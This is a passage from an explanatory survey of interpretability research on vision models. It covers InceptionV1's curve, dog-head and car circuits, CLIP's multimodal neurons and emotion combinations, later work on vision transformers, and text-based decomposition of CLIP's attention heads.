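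### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Clear curves are uncommon in photographs, and their radius and orientation aren't labelled. Researchers therefore drew their own curves and varied both properties. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Because the drawings had no objects or backgrounds, this rules out explanations that depend on a particular object or background.

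A neuron that seems to detect curves might respond to any shape with edges at roughly the right angle. The team tested this with corners made of two straight lines, which they gradually rounded. A corner activated the neuron when one of its lines was tangent to the neuron's preferred curve, but the activation grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges also produced a partial response over a narrow range of angles. That response is less of a problem than it seems, because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii.

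The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons detect curves, but their responses are fragile, and the team expected a search over all the pixels to find worse failures.

To test the family together, the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron. That neuron's activation fell gradually, and the neuron for the next orientation took over. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one feature, which ten separate descriptions could not have established. The team's more detailed plots show two large gaps in mixed3b and some smaller ones, although Olah and colleagues wrote that the family spans the full 360 degrees. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*,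 used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in the gaps, which suggests that the ten neurons were only part of the family.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

To learn how the network detects a curve, which these experiments don't show, the team followed the weights from one layer to the next. The first layer contains mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. The second layer combines Gabor filters that differ only in which side is dark, so its edge detectors respond whichever side is dark. The third layer assembles edges into short lines and tiny curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines these with line detectors to make the full curve detectors.

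At each step, the weights follow the tangent of the curve. In mixed3b, a 5 by 5 grid of weights links each early curve detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, and when their orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. The full detector is therefore active when small pieces of curve lie along its path with similar orientations, while pieces with opposed orientations reduce its activation.

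A hypothetical arch detector shows how this works. It takes input from three line detectors at three positions. From left to right, an arch rises, levels off and falls, so lines that fit this pattern get a weight of +2. Lines that slope the wrong way get −2, and the bias is −3.

| Earlier detector | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Level line | 0 | +2 | 0 |
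| Falling line | −2 | 0 | +2 |

If each line detector outputs 1 when its line is present and 0 otherwise, five simple drawings give these results:

| Drawing | Sum of weights and bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Arch (rising, level, falling) | 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Flattened arch (rising, level, level) | 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Level line | 0 + 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Rising line | 2 + 0 − 2 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
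| Bowl (falling, level, rising) | −2 + 2 − 2 − 3 = −5 | 0 |

The order is the same as for neuron 379, where good curves gave the highest values, followed by imperfect curves, straight lines and opposing curves. Without the negative weights, the bowl would score 2 − 3 = −1, no lower than a level line.

The top of an arch and the bottom of a bowl are both level, so line detectors can't tell them apart, but early curve detectors can. Suppose the invented neuron also takes input from a small-arch detector in the middle, with weight +2, and a small-bowl detector there, with weight −2. The sum then rises to 5 for the arch and falls to −7 for the bowl. In InceptionV1, the early curve detectors in mixed3a still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the ones in mixed3b don't, probably in part because opposing curves inhibit them.

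Rotating one detector's weights gives the detector for another orientation. Olah and colleagues call this kind of circuit equivariant, meaning that when the feature rotates, the weights rotate with it. Someone who understands one of the ten detectors therefore has most of what they need to understand the other nine. The symmetry also makes the explanation more credible, because it would be odd for ten unrelated neurons to have weights that look like rotated copies of each other.

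The weights shown in these diagrams are approximate. InceptionV1 computes the connection with a small filter that reduces the number of channels, then a ReLU, then a 5-by-5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two filters together and left out the ReLU. They also could not explain the role of many smaller weights. They saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, but a rare one could be spread across the smaller weights.

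Neurons in the next layers that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, with weights in the positions one would expect. The rest of the network therefore uses the response to curves. These connections do not show how much the curve detectors matter for naming the object in a photograph, which would take an ablation to measure.

### A hand-written replacement

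If the explanation is right, someone should be able to write the weights without copying them from the trained network. The team did this with a small Python program. According to Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. Almost all of the roughly 50,000 parameters followed from a few rules about tangents and rotation.

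*Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the hand-written neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* similarly describes the match as significant mimicry. Both descriptions are qualitative, and drawn curves are the easiest case. The artificial neurons were less robust to changes in colour and texture than the originals, so the rules for lines and curves don't account for everything the trained neurons can do. A fuller reconstruction would presumably have to include the many colour and texture detectors in InceptionV1's early layers.

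In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Nanda calls the work on curves a gold standard for interpretability. He says the team put the hand-written neurons into the network's circuit and compared its performance. This is a harder test than matching responses to drawings, because later layers must be able to use the replacements.

The reconstruction proves that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It doesn't prove by itself that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, since a different one might respond similarly to the same drawings. The evidence that InceptionV1 does use it comes from the trained weights, which show the tangent pattern directly. Reading weights can lead a researcher to see a pattern that contributes little to curve detection, and building a network from the pattern alone helps check for this mistake.

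### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit is in InceptionV1's early layers. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. ImageNet includes around a hundred dog breeds, so a network trained on it needs many neurons for dogs. Some of InceptionV1's dog neurons respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to either pathway. A simpler detector would respond to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the receptive field. In InceptionV1, the neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

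In a simplified version of the circuit, $l$ and $r$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - l)$, and the final neuron adds them. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 1. If both are 1, they cancel in each pathway and the output is 0. This is why Olah and colleagues say that the circuit partly resembles an XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The real circuit is less tidy, and signals from some parts of the head reach the final neurons by routes that skip the two pathways.

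The team tested this account by editing the network, and Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused it to misclassify animals facing right. The proposed circuit specifically predicts this result, which would be unexpected if the network detected only a jumble of snouts and fur. The evidence is weaker than for curves because a dog's head is harder to draw than an arc and the team did not rebuild this circuit by hand.

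### A car detector that disappears

A third circuit is less encouraging, although its weights are as readable as those of a curve detector. One neuron in mixed4c, a layer in the second half of the network, detects cars. It has positive weights from window detectors towards the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors towards the bottom.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons with little downside, since cars and dogs rarely appear together.

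The network had a clean car detector before it mixed the car and dog signals, so the mixing is not a failure to tell the two apart. If it were, one would expect the signals to be mixed from the start. A need to save space is a plausible explanation, as in the synthetic networks of Elhage and colleagues, but one circuit can't show that it caused the mixing here.

Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to the whole approach and hoped researchers might find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to do roughly that.

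### How far the result extends

The team expected to spend about a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They argued that this overstates the effort needed to understand a neuron family, because its main function is often clear after a glance at its visualisations and top images. But user studies and Geirhos and colleagues have since called that kind of evidence into question, and the case for the curve detectors is convincing because of the months of extra work.

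Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in early vision. Early vision, the first five layers, has 1,056 neurons, so the team understood about 850 of them. The other 2,150 or so are about a quarter of the roughly 9,000 neurons in later layers. These estimates rest on the team's own judgement, and the team studied a few neurons for months and many others for minutes. Olah said in the same talk that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

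Curves may also have been too easy a choice. Neuroscientists had already found cells that detect curves in animals, and it is easy to see how edges could be combined into a curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly answers this objection. In a systematic review of mixed3a, the researchers found fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They hadn't expected this feature, although it makes sense in hindsight, since a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast at its boundary. So the method can reveal features that nobody had thought of. But these neurons are even closer to the pixels than the curve detectors, so finding them provides little evidence about whether the method would work as well in later layers.

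Even in mixed3b, some neurons can't be described simply as detecting a basic shape or a recognisable object. One layer later, a neuron detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, though it at first looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses. The team considered the choice between "curve" and "cup" partly a matter of judgement.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the labour. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) proposes removing connections while trying to preserve a chosen feature, as a way to automate and validate the search for circuits like those in InceptionV1. Gorton's sparse autoencoders support the original finding by showing that curve detection in the network is not confined to the neurons people had inspected. But finding more features that detect curves takes much less work than explaining and rebuilding the circuit behind them.

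The third claim in *Zoom In* had the least support at the time. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, but called this evidence anecdotal. Later comparisons of features across networks have tested the claim more directly. Nanda warns that many of the methods won't carry over. The curve work relied on features that rotate, stimuli that anyone can draw, and fixed weights between neighbouring positions. The drawings would still work on a vision transformer, since it also takes in images, but its attention heads have no fixed 5-by-5 grid of weights to read.

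## Neurons for people, places and emotions in CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported neurons in CLIP that respond to images with no shape in common, such as a photograph of a film character and a picture of the character's written name. InceptionV1's curve detectors, by contrast, only have to match a shape. The researchers compared the CLIP neurons to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain.

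### Concept cells in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, and fine wires on the electrodes picked up signals from nearby cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell fire, then showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

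In these later sessions they recorded 993 units, each either one cell or several neighbouring cells whose signals they couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. For 51 of the 132, the response held across different views of the same subject. One unit fired for seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, and for the letters of her name. It also fired when she was dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in that costume. Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a subject and its written name.

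People often call such cells "grandmother cells", after a 1960s proposal that a cell might respond to a familiar person such as one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any of their cells stood for only one person. Some responded to two people, and each patient had seen only a tiny sample of possible pictures. They reasoned that if half an hour was enough to find a picture that made a cell fire, the cell probably responds to other things too. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a follow-up study in which a cell fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

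### The Spider-Man neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoders of several CLIP models, chiefly RN50x4, an enlarged version of the convolutional network ResNet-50. Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". The image encoder receives the word as pixels, and CLIP's text encoder plays no part in the response. For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not to drawings of faces or to text.

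To count as an abstract concept neuron, a neuron has to respond to one subject in several forms, including written words. It also has to be selective, because a neuron that responded to any writing would respond to "spider" too. It should also affect the network's output, since otherwise the response may be an unused by-product. Researchers can test all three properties in a network, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues could test only the first two because they recorded cells without altering their activity.

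Neuron 244 clearly responds to its subject in different forms, but it is less selective than the Halle Berry cell. It responds to heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, and also to spiders, which are related to the character mainly through his name and costume.

CLIP's training encourages such neurons to develop. The caption of a photograph of a politician often names the politician, so the image encoder has to represent who is in the picture as well as what the person looks like. Feucht and Bau similarly argue in their course notes that matching images to captions requires high-level features, but they find it surprising that some of these features are localised in single neurons.

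To estimate how many neurons have a clear meaning, the OpenAI team sampled 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 percent interpretable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent. Another 18 percent were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and 6 percent remained unexplained. The interval covers the uncertainty from sampling only 50 neurons but not errors of judgement, and the team based its first analysis of the layer on optimised images and the photographs and words that activated each neuron most, all of which come from the extremes of a neuron's range.

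Besides people, the team found neurons for holidays, brands, religions, art styles, historical periods and the number of times a person appears in a picture. A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

### Visualising one theme at a time

A neuron that responds to faces, logos and words is hard to show in one optimised image, so Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the search towards a theme that the researcher chooses. They collect pictures on the theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish them from ordinary pictures. Then they look for an image $x$ that maximises

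$$f(g(x)) + w^T\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them, so the first term is the objective of ordinary feature visualisation. In the second term, $\nabla f$ is the neuron's sensitivity to each earlier activation, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The product estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the neuron, and the probe's weights $w$ increase the objective when those contributions are typical of the theme.

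Suppose the earlier layer has one feature for eyes and one for letters, and the face probe gives them weights of +1 and −1. One image raises the neuron's activation to 3 through the eyes feature, and another does so through the letters feature. Ordinary feature visualisation gives both images a score of 3. With the extra term, the first image scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the second scores 3 − 3 = 0, so the search moves towards faces. A simpler term, $w^T g(x)$, would reward eyes even if they did not contribute to the neuron's activation, and the team found that it gave much worse images.

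A face generated this way shows which kind of face activates the neuron most, but because the researcher chose to generate a face, the picture isn't evidence that the neuron responds strongly to faces. The team also had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons it couldn't explain.

### Testing selectivity with the Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

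"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" tested the Trump neuron in much the same way as the curve detectors were tested. It divided the neuron's range of activation into equal steps, from the most negative value to the highest, and searched for a fixed number of images in each. Filling the most extreme steps required checking millions of images. Nick Cammarata then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political slogans as well as photographs. This is good evidence that the neuron's strong activations are selective for Trump-related images.

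These plots measure precision, the share of strongly activating images that show the subject, but not recall, the share of the subject's images that activate the neuron strongly. For example, a hypothetical collection of a million images might include 1,000 that show the subject. If the neuron exceeds 30 standard deviations on 100 images, 92 of which show the subject, its precision is 92 percent. If the other 908 images of the subject have activations near zero, the neuron misses about 91 percent of the subject's images. Yet a small sample of images with near-zero activations would probably include none of those 908, because they would make up less than 0.1 percent of such images.

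A second experiment started from the subject instead, using web photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches. The team kept photographs with a clear view of the face and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. The median was much lower for associates of Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, than for Trump himself. This partly addresses the problem of recall, but only for clear photographs of people giving speeches.

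While labelling, the team noticed that four images related to black and gay rights had strongly negative activations. They searched the web for 20 more and found activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King were consistently at −4 or below. These activations were measured before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the next layer can't use them to tell a rainbow flag from any other image with a negative activation.

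### Neurons for parts of the world

About 4 percent of the neurons in the layer seem to represent geographical regions under a fairly strict definition, and as many as 8 percent under a looser one. To estimate this, the team rendered English words as images and listed the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5 percent, all five words were explicitly geographical. This count misses cases such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team also estimated how many of the remaining neurons were regional.

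Region neurons respond to a region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. Each model has a different set of region neurons. All the models have an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with a Europe neuron.

Cammarata also sorted more than 400 images for a neuron the team associated with East Africa, and found that its meaning changed with the strength of the activation. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss what the neuron usually responds to. The neuron's name is also doubtful, because the country name that activates it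 most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

Some associations are plainly prejudiced. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Auditors can use such neurons to decide where to look for unfair treatment of people, though the neurons don't prove that it occurs.

### Combining neurons into emotions

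Dozens of neurons in CLIP respond to emotions. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and a surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden. English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked how the model matches pictures to words like "jealous".

CLIP scores an image against a sentence by comparing two vectors. Let $x$ be the activations of the image encoder's neurons and $t$ the sentence's vector from the text encoder. If one treats the attention layer at the end of the image encoder as linear, the score is roughly

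$$\frac{x^T W t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|},$$

where $W$ is a matrix of fixed weights. For a given sentence, $Wt$ is a list of weights, one for each image neuron, and it shows which neurons raise the sentence's score. The team calculated these lists for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous" and used a sparse classifier to pick out the neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. They then removed neurons that responded to fragments of text.

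This method represents "jealous" as a success neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, and "bored" as relaxation plus grumpiness. "Intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart, minus sickness. As a simplified example, suppose the neurons for "jealous" and "bored" each have weight 1 and are either on (1) or off (0). A picture of someone scowling beside another person's trophy would activate success and grumpiness, so it would score 2 for "jealous" and 1 for "bored". Someone scowling on a sofa would activate relaxation and grumpiness, which scores 1 for "jealous" and 2 for "bored".

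Because the formula is approximate, the team also gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each published combination, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. For the neurons they tested, this meets the third requirement, that changing a neuron changes the output. It doesn't show how much those neurons matter for an ordinary photograph, where hundreds of others are active, and the team didn't test the other neurons in each combination.

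The combinations also contain some undesirable associations. The combination for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture.

### Three neurons per class

The team also measured how much information the neurons carry about ordinary objects. They trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs from the layer's activations, with a penalty that removed most of the weights. The probe used about three neurons per class, or about 3,000 weights in total, compared with about 2.6 million in a full probe. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 56.4 percent of images, versus 0.5 percent for random guessing.

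That is poor for a modern classifier but very good for one that uses so few neurons. Its weights are also easy to interpret. A bird neuron supports classes such as magpie and albatross, and a neuron for string instruments supports violin and banjo. The neurons roughly follow the hierarchy that ImageNet's designers used to arrange its classes, although CLIP's training didn't include it. However, the probe learned its weights from ImageNet labels, so it shows how a classifier could use these neurons rather than how CLIP itself uses them.

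### Topics rather than concepts

Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have used for the human cells, because they think it encourages people to overinterpret the artificial ones. They prefer to think of CLIP's neurons as topic features, like the broad subjects that language models pick up from text. We would expect a neuron for the topic "morning" to respond to breakfast, and one of CLIP's does. Similarly, the Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, but more weakly.

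The idea that CLIP's neurons represent topics also fits with which neurons it lacks. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise through a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. It has no exact counterpart to the Jennifer Aniston cell, only a neuron for *Friends* that responds to her. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs came from San Francisco, yet they found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction in activation space or in some more complicated structure, in which case a list of individual neurons would not reveal it.

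CLIP responds to written words partly by their spelling. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, subtracted the average activation over many words, and looked for each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". But those of "France" included "Francis" and "Pairs" along with "French" and "Paris", whereas a method trained on text gave Austria, Belgium and Germany. One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The team called such neurons "conjoined" because their meanings seem to overlap in one superficial respect, although the team couldn't rule out coincidence. CLIP also recognises scripts such as Arabic and Chinese well enough to activate the matching region neurons, but the team found no case where it understood a word written in those scripts.

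The comparison with the brain is therefore closer in some ways than the famous examples suggest, since the human cells also respond to associated people. But the human evidence is in dispute. Feucht and Bau find the comparison a little odd, and report that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the researchers behind the 2005 study, now doubts that line of work. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) found that networks trained on images and text explain patterns of activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained on images alone. Its brain scans couldn't distinguish individual cells, so the result doesn't show that CLIP's neurons work like concept cells.

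### Later tests, and transformer versions of CLIP

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, tested one subject, colour, more systematically. They made 495,000 images of colour words in which the word named one colour, the lettering was a second and the background a third, such as "red" in green letters on blue. For every neuron in a convolutional CLIP, they took the images that activated it most and calculated three shares for each colour: how much of the total activation came from images with that colour as the word, as the lettering and as the background. They counted a neuron as multimodal if it scored highly on all three for the same colour. No image has the same colour in two places, so the three shares can't add up to more than 1, and a perfectly balanced neuron would score a third on each.

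Few neurons met this standard. Many more responded to written words, especially in the deepest layers, and some responded to any word. The multimodal colour neurons appeared in earlier layers than the person and region neurons, perhaps because colour is a simpler property. So, at least for colours, neurons as broad as the Spider-Man neuron may be less common in CLIP than the early examples suggested.

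The vision transformer version of CLIP has no final convolutional layer to inspect, and its residual stream has no privileged basis. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that feature visualisation mostly failed on the attention heads' queries, keys and values but worked on the neurons in the MLP blocks. One neuron in the tenth layer responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which Ghiasi and colleagues summed up as morbidity. Another responded to loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, and a third seemed to detect views from above. The researchers saw no such neurons in vision transformers trained only to classify images.

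These are selected examples, with no estimate of how common such neurons are. The evidence consists of optimised images and the ImageNet photographs that activate each neuron most, so it doesn't show whether the morbidity neuron would respond to the written word "death". *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons of several vision transformers automatically, and kept only labels whose similarity score passed a threshold. In CLIP, an average of 309 neurons per layer had labels that passed. The labels were mostly simple concepts such as colours in early layers, and more complex concepts in later ones. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) tested a larger CLIP transformer on 500 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, and found some MLP neurons that were selective for a single shape or colour and others with no clear preference.

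In a transformer, it may be better to look for features in directions than in individual neurons. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sparse feature in CLIP that responds to car accidents in both news photographs and stylised illustrations. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, had only narrower features, such as one for crumpled metal. However, a photograph and an illustration of a crash share some shapes, so this is an easier test than whether a feature also responds to a written word.

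Tests that use written words need unrelated words as a control. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found neurons in CLIP transformers whose top images had only the presence of text in common. These neurons responded to the shapes of letters regardless of meaning, and belonged to different attention heads from neurons for things like mallards and film cameras. A researcher who tested one of them only with the word "spider" could easily mistake it for a spider neuron.

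In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how a CLIP transformer gets from an image to an abstract word. They collected icons for words such as "angry", which artists often draw as a flame or an upset face. To find features in each layer, they trained a transcoder, a small network that approximates an MLP block using a large dictionary. Each dictionary had 49,152 entries, with at most 1,024 active at a time. Starting from the score for the abstract word, they worked backwards and divided the credit among the features that had raised it. If a fire feature contributed 3 and a pink feature 1, fire would receive 75 percent of the credit and pink 25 percent.

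Features for colours, shapes and recognisable objects accounted for much of the score for icons without the written word. Three annotators examined 300 of the strongest links between an object or property and an abstract word. Among the links on which a majority agreed, they judged that 74.6 percent showed a specific relation, such as fire standing for anger, compared with 22.9 percent when the researchers paired the features with the wrong words. For icons that consisted mainly of the written word, the paths led from simple shapes to features for text, so the picture of a flame and the word "angry" raised the same score through partly different features.

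Goh and colleagues, by contrast, found single neurons where such routes meet. Ding and colleagues traced each circuit back from the final score, where the routes have to meet in any case, so their results don't show whether one feature in the transformer responds to both the flame and the word. The names of the features are also less certain than the paths. An AI model listed what was visible in each icon, and each feature's label had to come from that list, so the method could not have named a feature after something absent from the picture.

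The causal evidence is stronger. Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the most important paths, which accounted for half of the credit, and the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about seven at one of the higher noise levels. The same noise on randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. In the opposite test, they kept the circuit and only 3 to 4 percent of the active features outside it, which nearly restored the original score. These tests used only icons, which artists design to be read at a glance and which can include symbols, such as a flame for anger, that rarely appear in photographs of people.

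## Attention heads in CLIP

CLIP's image and text vectors share one space, so researchers can compare a single attention head's contribution to the image vector with text descriptions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to work out what individual heads do.

### Splitting the image vector

CLIP's image vector $M(I)$ is the final CLS token multiplied by a fixed matrix $P$, which maps it into the space shared with text. The residual stream makes that token a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the products, so the image vector is a sum too:

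$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l} P m^l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\, \alpha_i^{l,h} W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the CLS token's starting value and $m^l$ is what the MLP block in layer $l$ adds to it. The last sum covers every layer $l$, head $h$ and token $i$. In that sum, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, and $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The formula omits the final layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues record its mean and standard deviation for each image, so they can treat it as a fixed linear step.

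In an invented example, a picture of a red ball on grass is divided into two patches and processed by two heads. The shared space has one coordinate for "round" and one for "red". The shape head gives the ball patch an attention weight of 0.75 and its matrices turn that patch into (4, 0), so the patch contributes (3, 0). The colour head gives both patches a weight of 0.5 and turns them into (0, 4) and (0, −2).

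| | Ball patch | Grass patch | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape head | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Colour head | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Total for the patch | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | (3, 1) |

If the text vector for "red" is (0, 1), its inner product with the image vector is 1. The colour head supplies all of it, with 2 from the ball and −1 from the grass.

The table contains only direct contributions. For example, the colour head may rely on an earlier layer that separated the ball from the grass, but the sum doesn't include this indirect contribution. The method also doesn't show how heads pass information to one another.

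### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They replaced parts of the sum with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured how often the model chose the right class name. Replacing the contributions of all the MLP blocks lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 67.0 percent in the smallest model (ViT-B-16), from 75.3 to 74.1 in ViT-L-14 and from 78.0 to 76.3 in ViT-H-14. Replacing the contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when they replaced those four too.

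The MLP blocks may matter more on other kinds of images. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) kept only the attention heads' contributions in a large OpenCLIP model and set the rest to zero. Average accuracy over ten datasets fell from 70 to 62 percent. Replacing the other contributions with zeros instead of averages probably explains some of the difference.

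### Choosing descriptions with TextSpan

The last four layers of ViT-L-14 have 64 heads. To describe them, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for texts that account for most of the variation in a head's output. If $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the head's output vectors for $K$ images and $\bar{c}$ is their average, the aim is to find a set of texts $T$ with a high value of

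$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \mathrm{Proj}_T (c_k - \bar{c}) \right\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that the texts' directions can express. TextSpan builds the set one text at a time:

1. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
2. Take the inner product of every description with every head output, and choose the description whose products vary most across images.
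3. Remove the chosen direction from the head outputs and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough.

Suppose a head's outputs have a variance of 4 along "red", (1, 0), and an independent variance of 1 along "triangle", (0, 1). A third candidate, "red triangle", is (0.8, 0.6). In the first round, "red" scores 4, "red triangle" scores 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 2.92 and "triangle" scores 1, so TextSpan picks "red". It then removes that direction, which reduces "red triangle" to (0, 0.6) and its score to 0.36, so TextSpan picks "triangle" next. Without the removal, the list would fill with near-repeats of the first choice.

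The pool contained 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. After looking at early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The added descriptions make heads for those properties easier to find. TextSpan can't name a property that is missing from the pool.

As a check, they replaced each of the 64 heads' outputs with its projection onto 60 chosen texts and replaced everything else in the sum with averages. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8 percent, compared with 75.3 for the full model. This is weak evidence that the texts were well chosen, because each head's weight matrix has a rank of only 64, and almost any 60 independent directions would preserve most of the head's output. The comparison with other pools is stronger evidence, since the ChatGPT descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors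 did at every set size from 10 to 60.

### What the heads specialise in

Some heads have lists with an obvious theme:

| Head in ViT-L-14 | Some of its top five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | charcoal gray, sepia-toned photograph, red | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number fifteen | Number |
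| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | Place |

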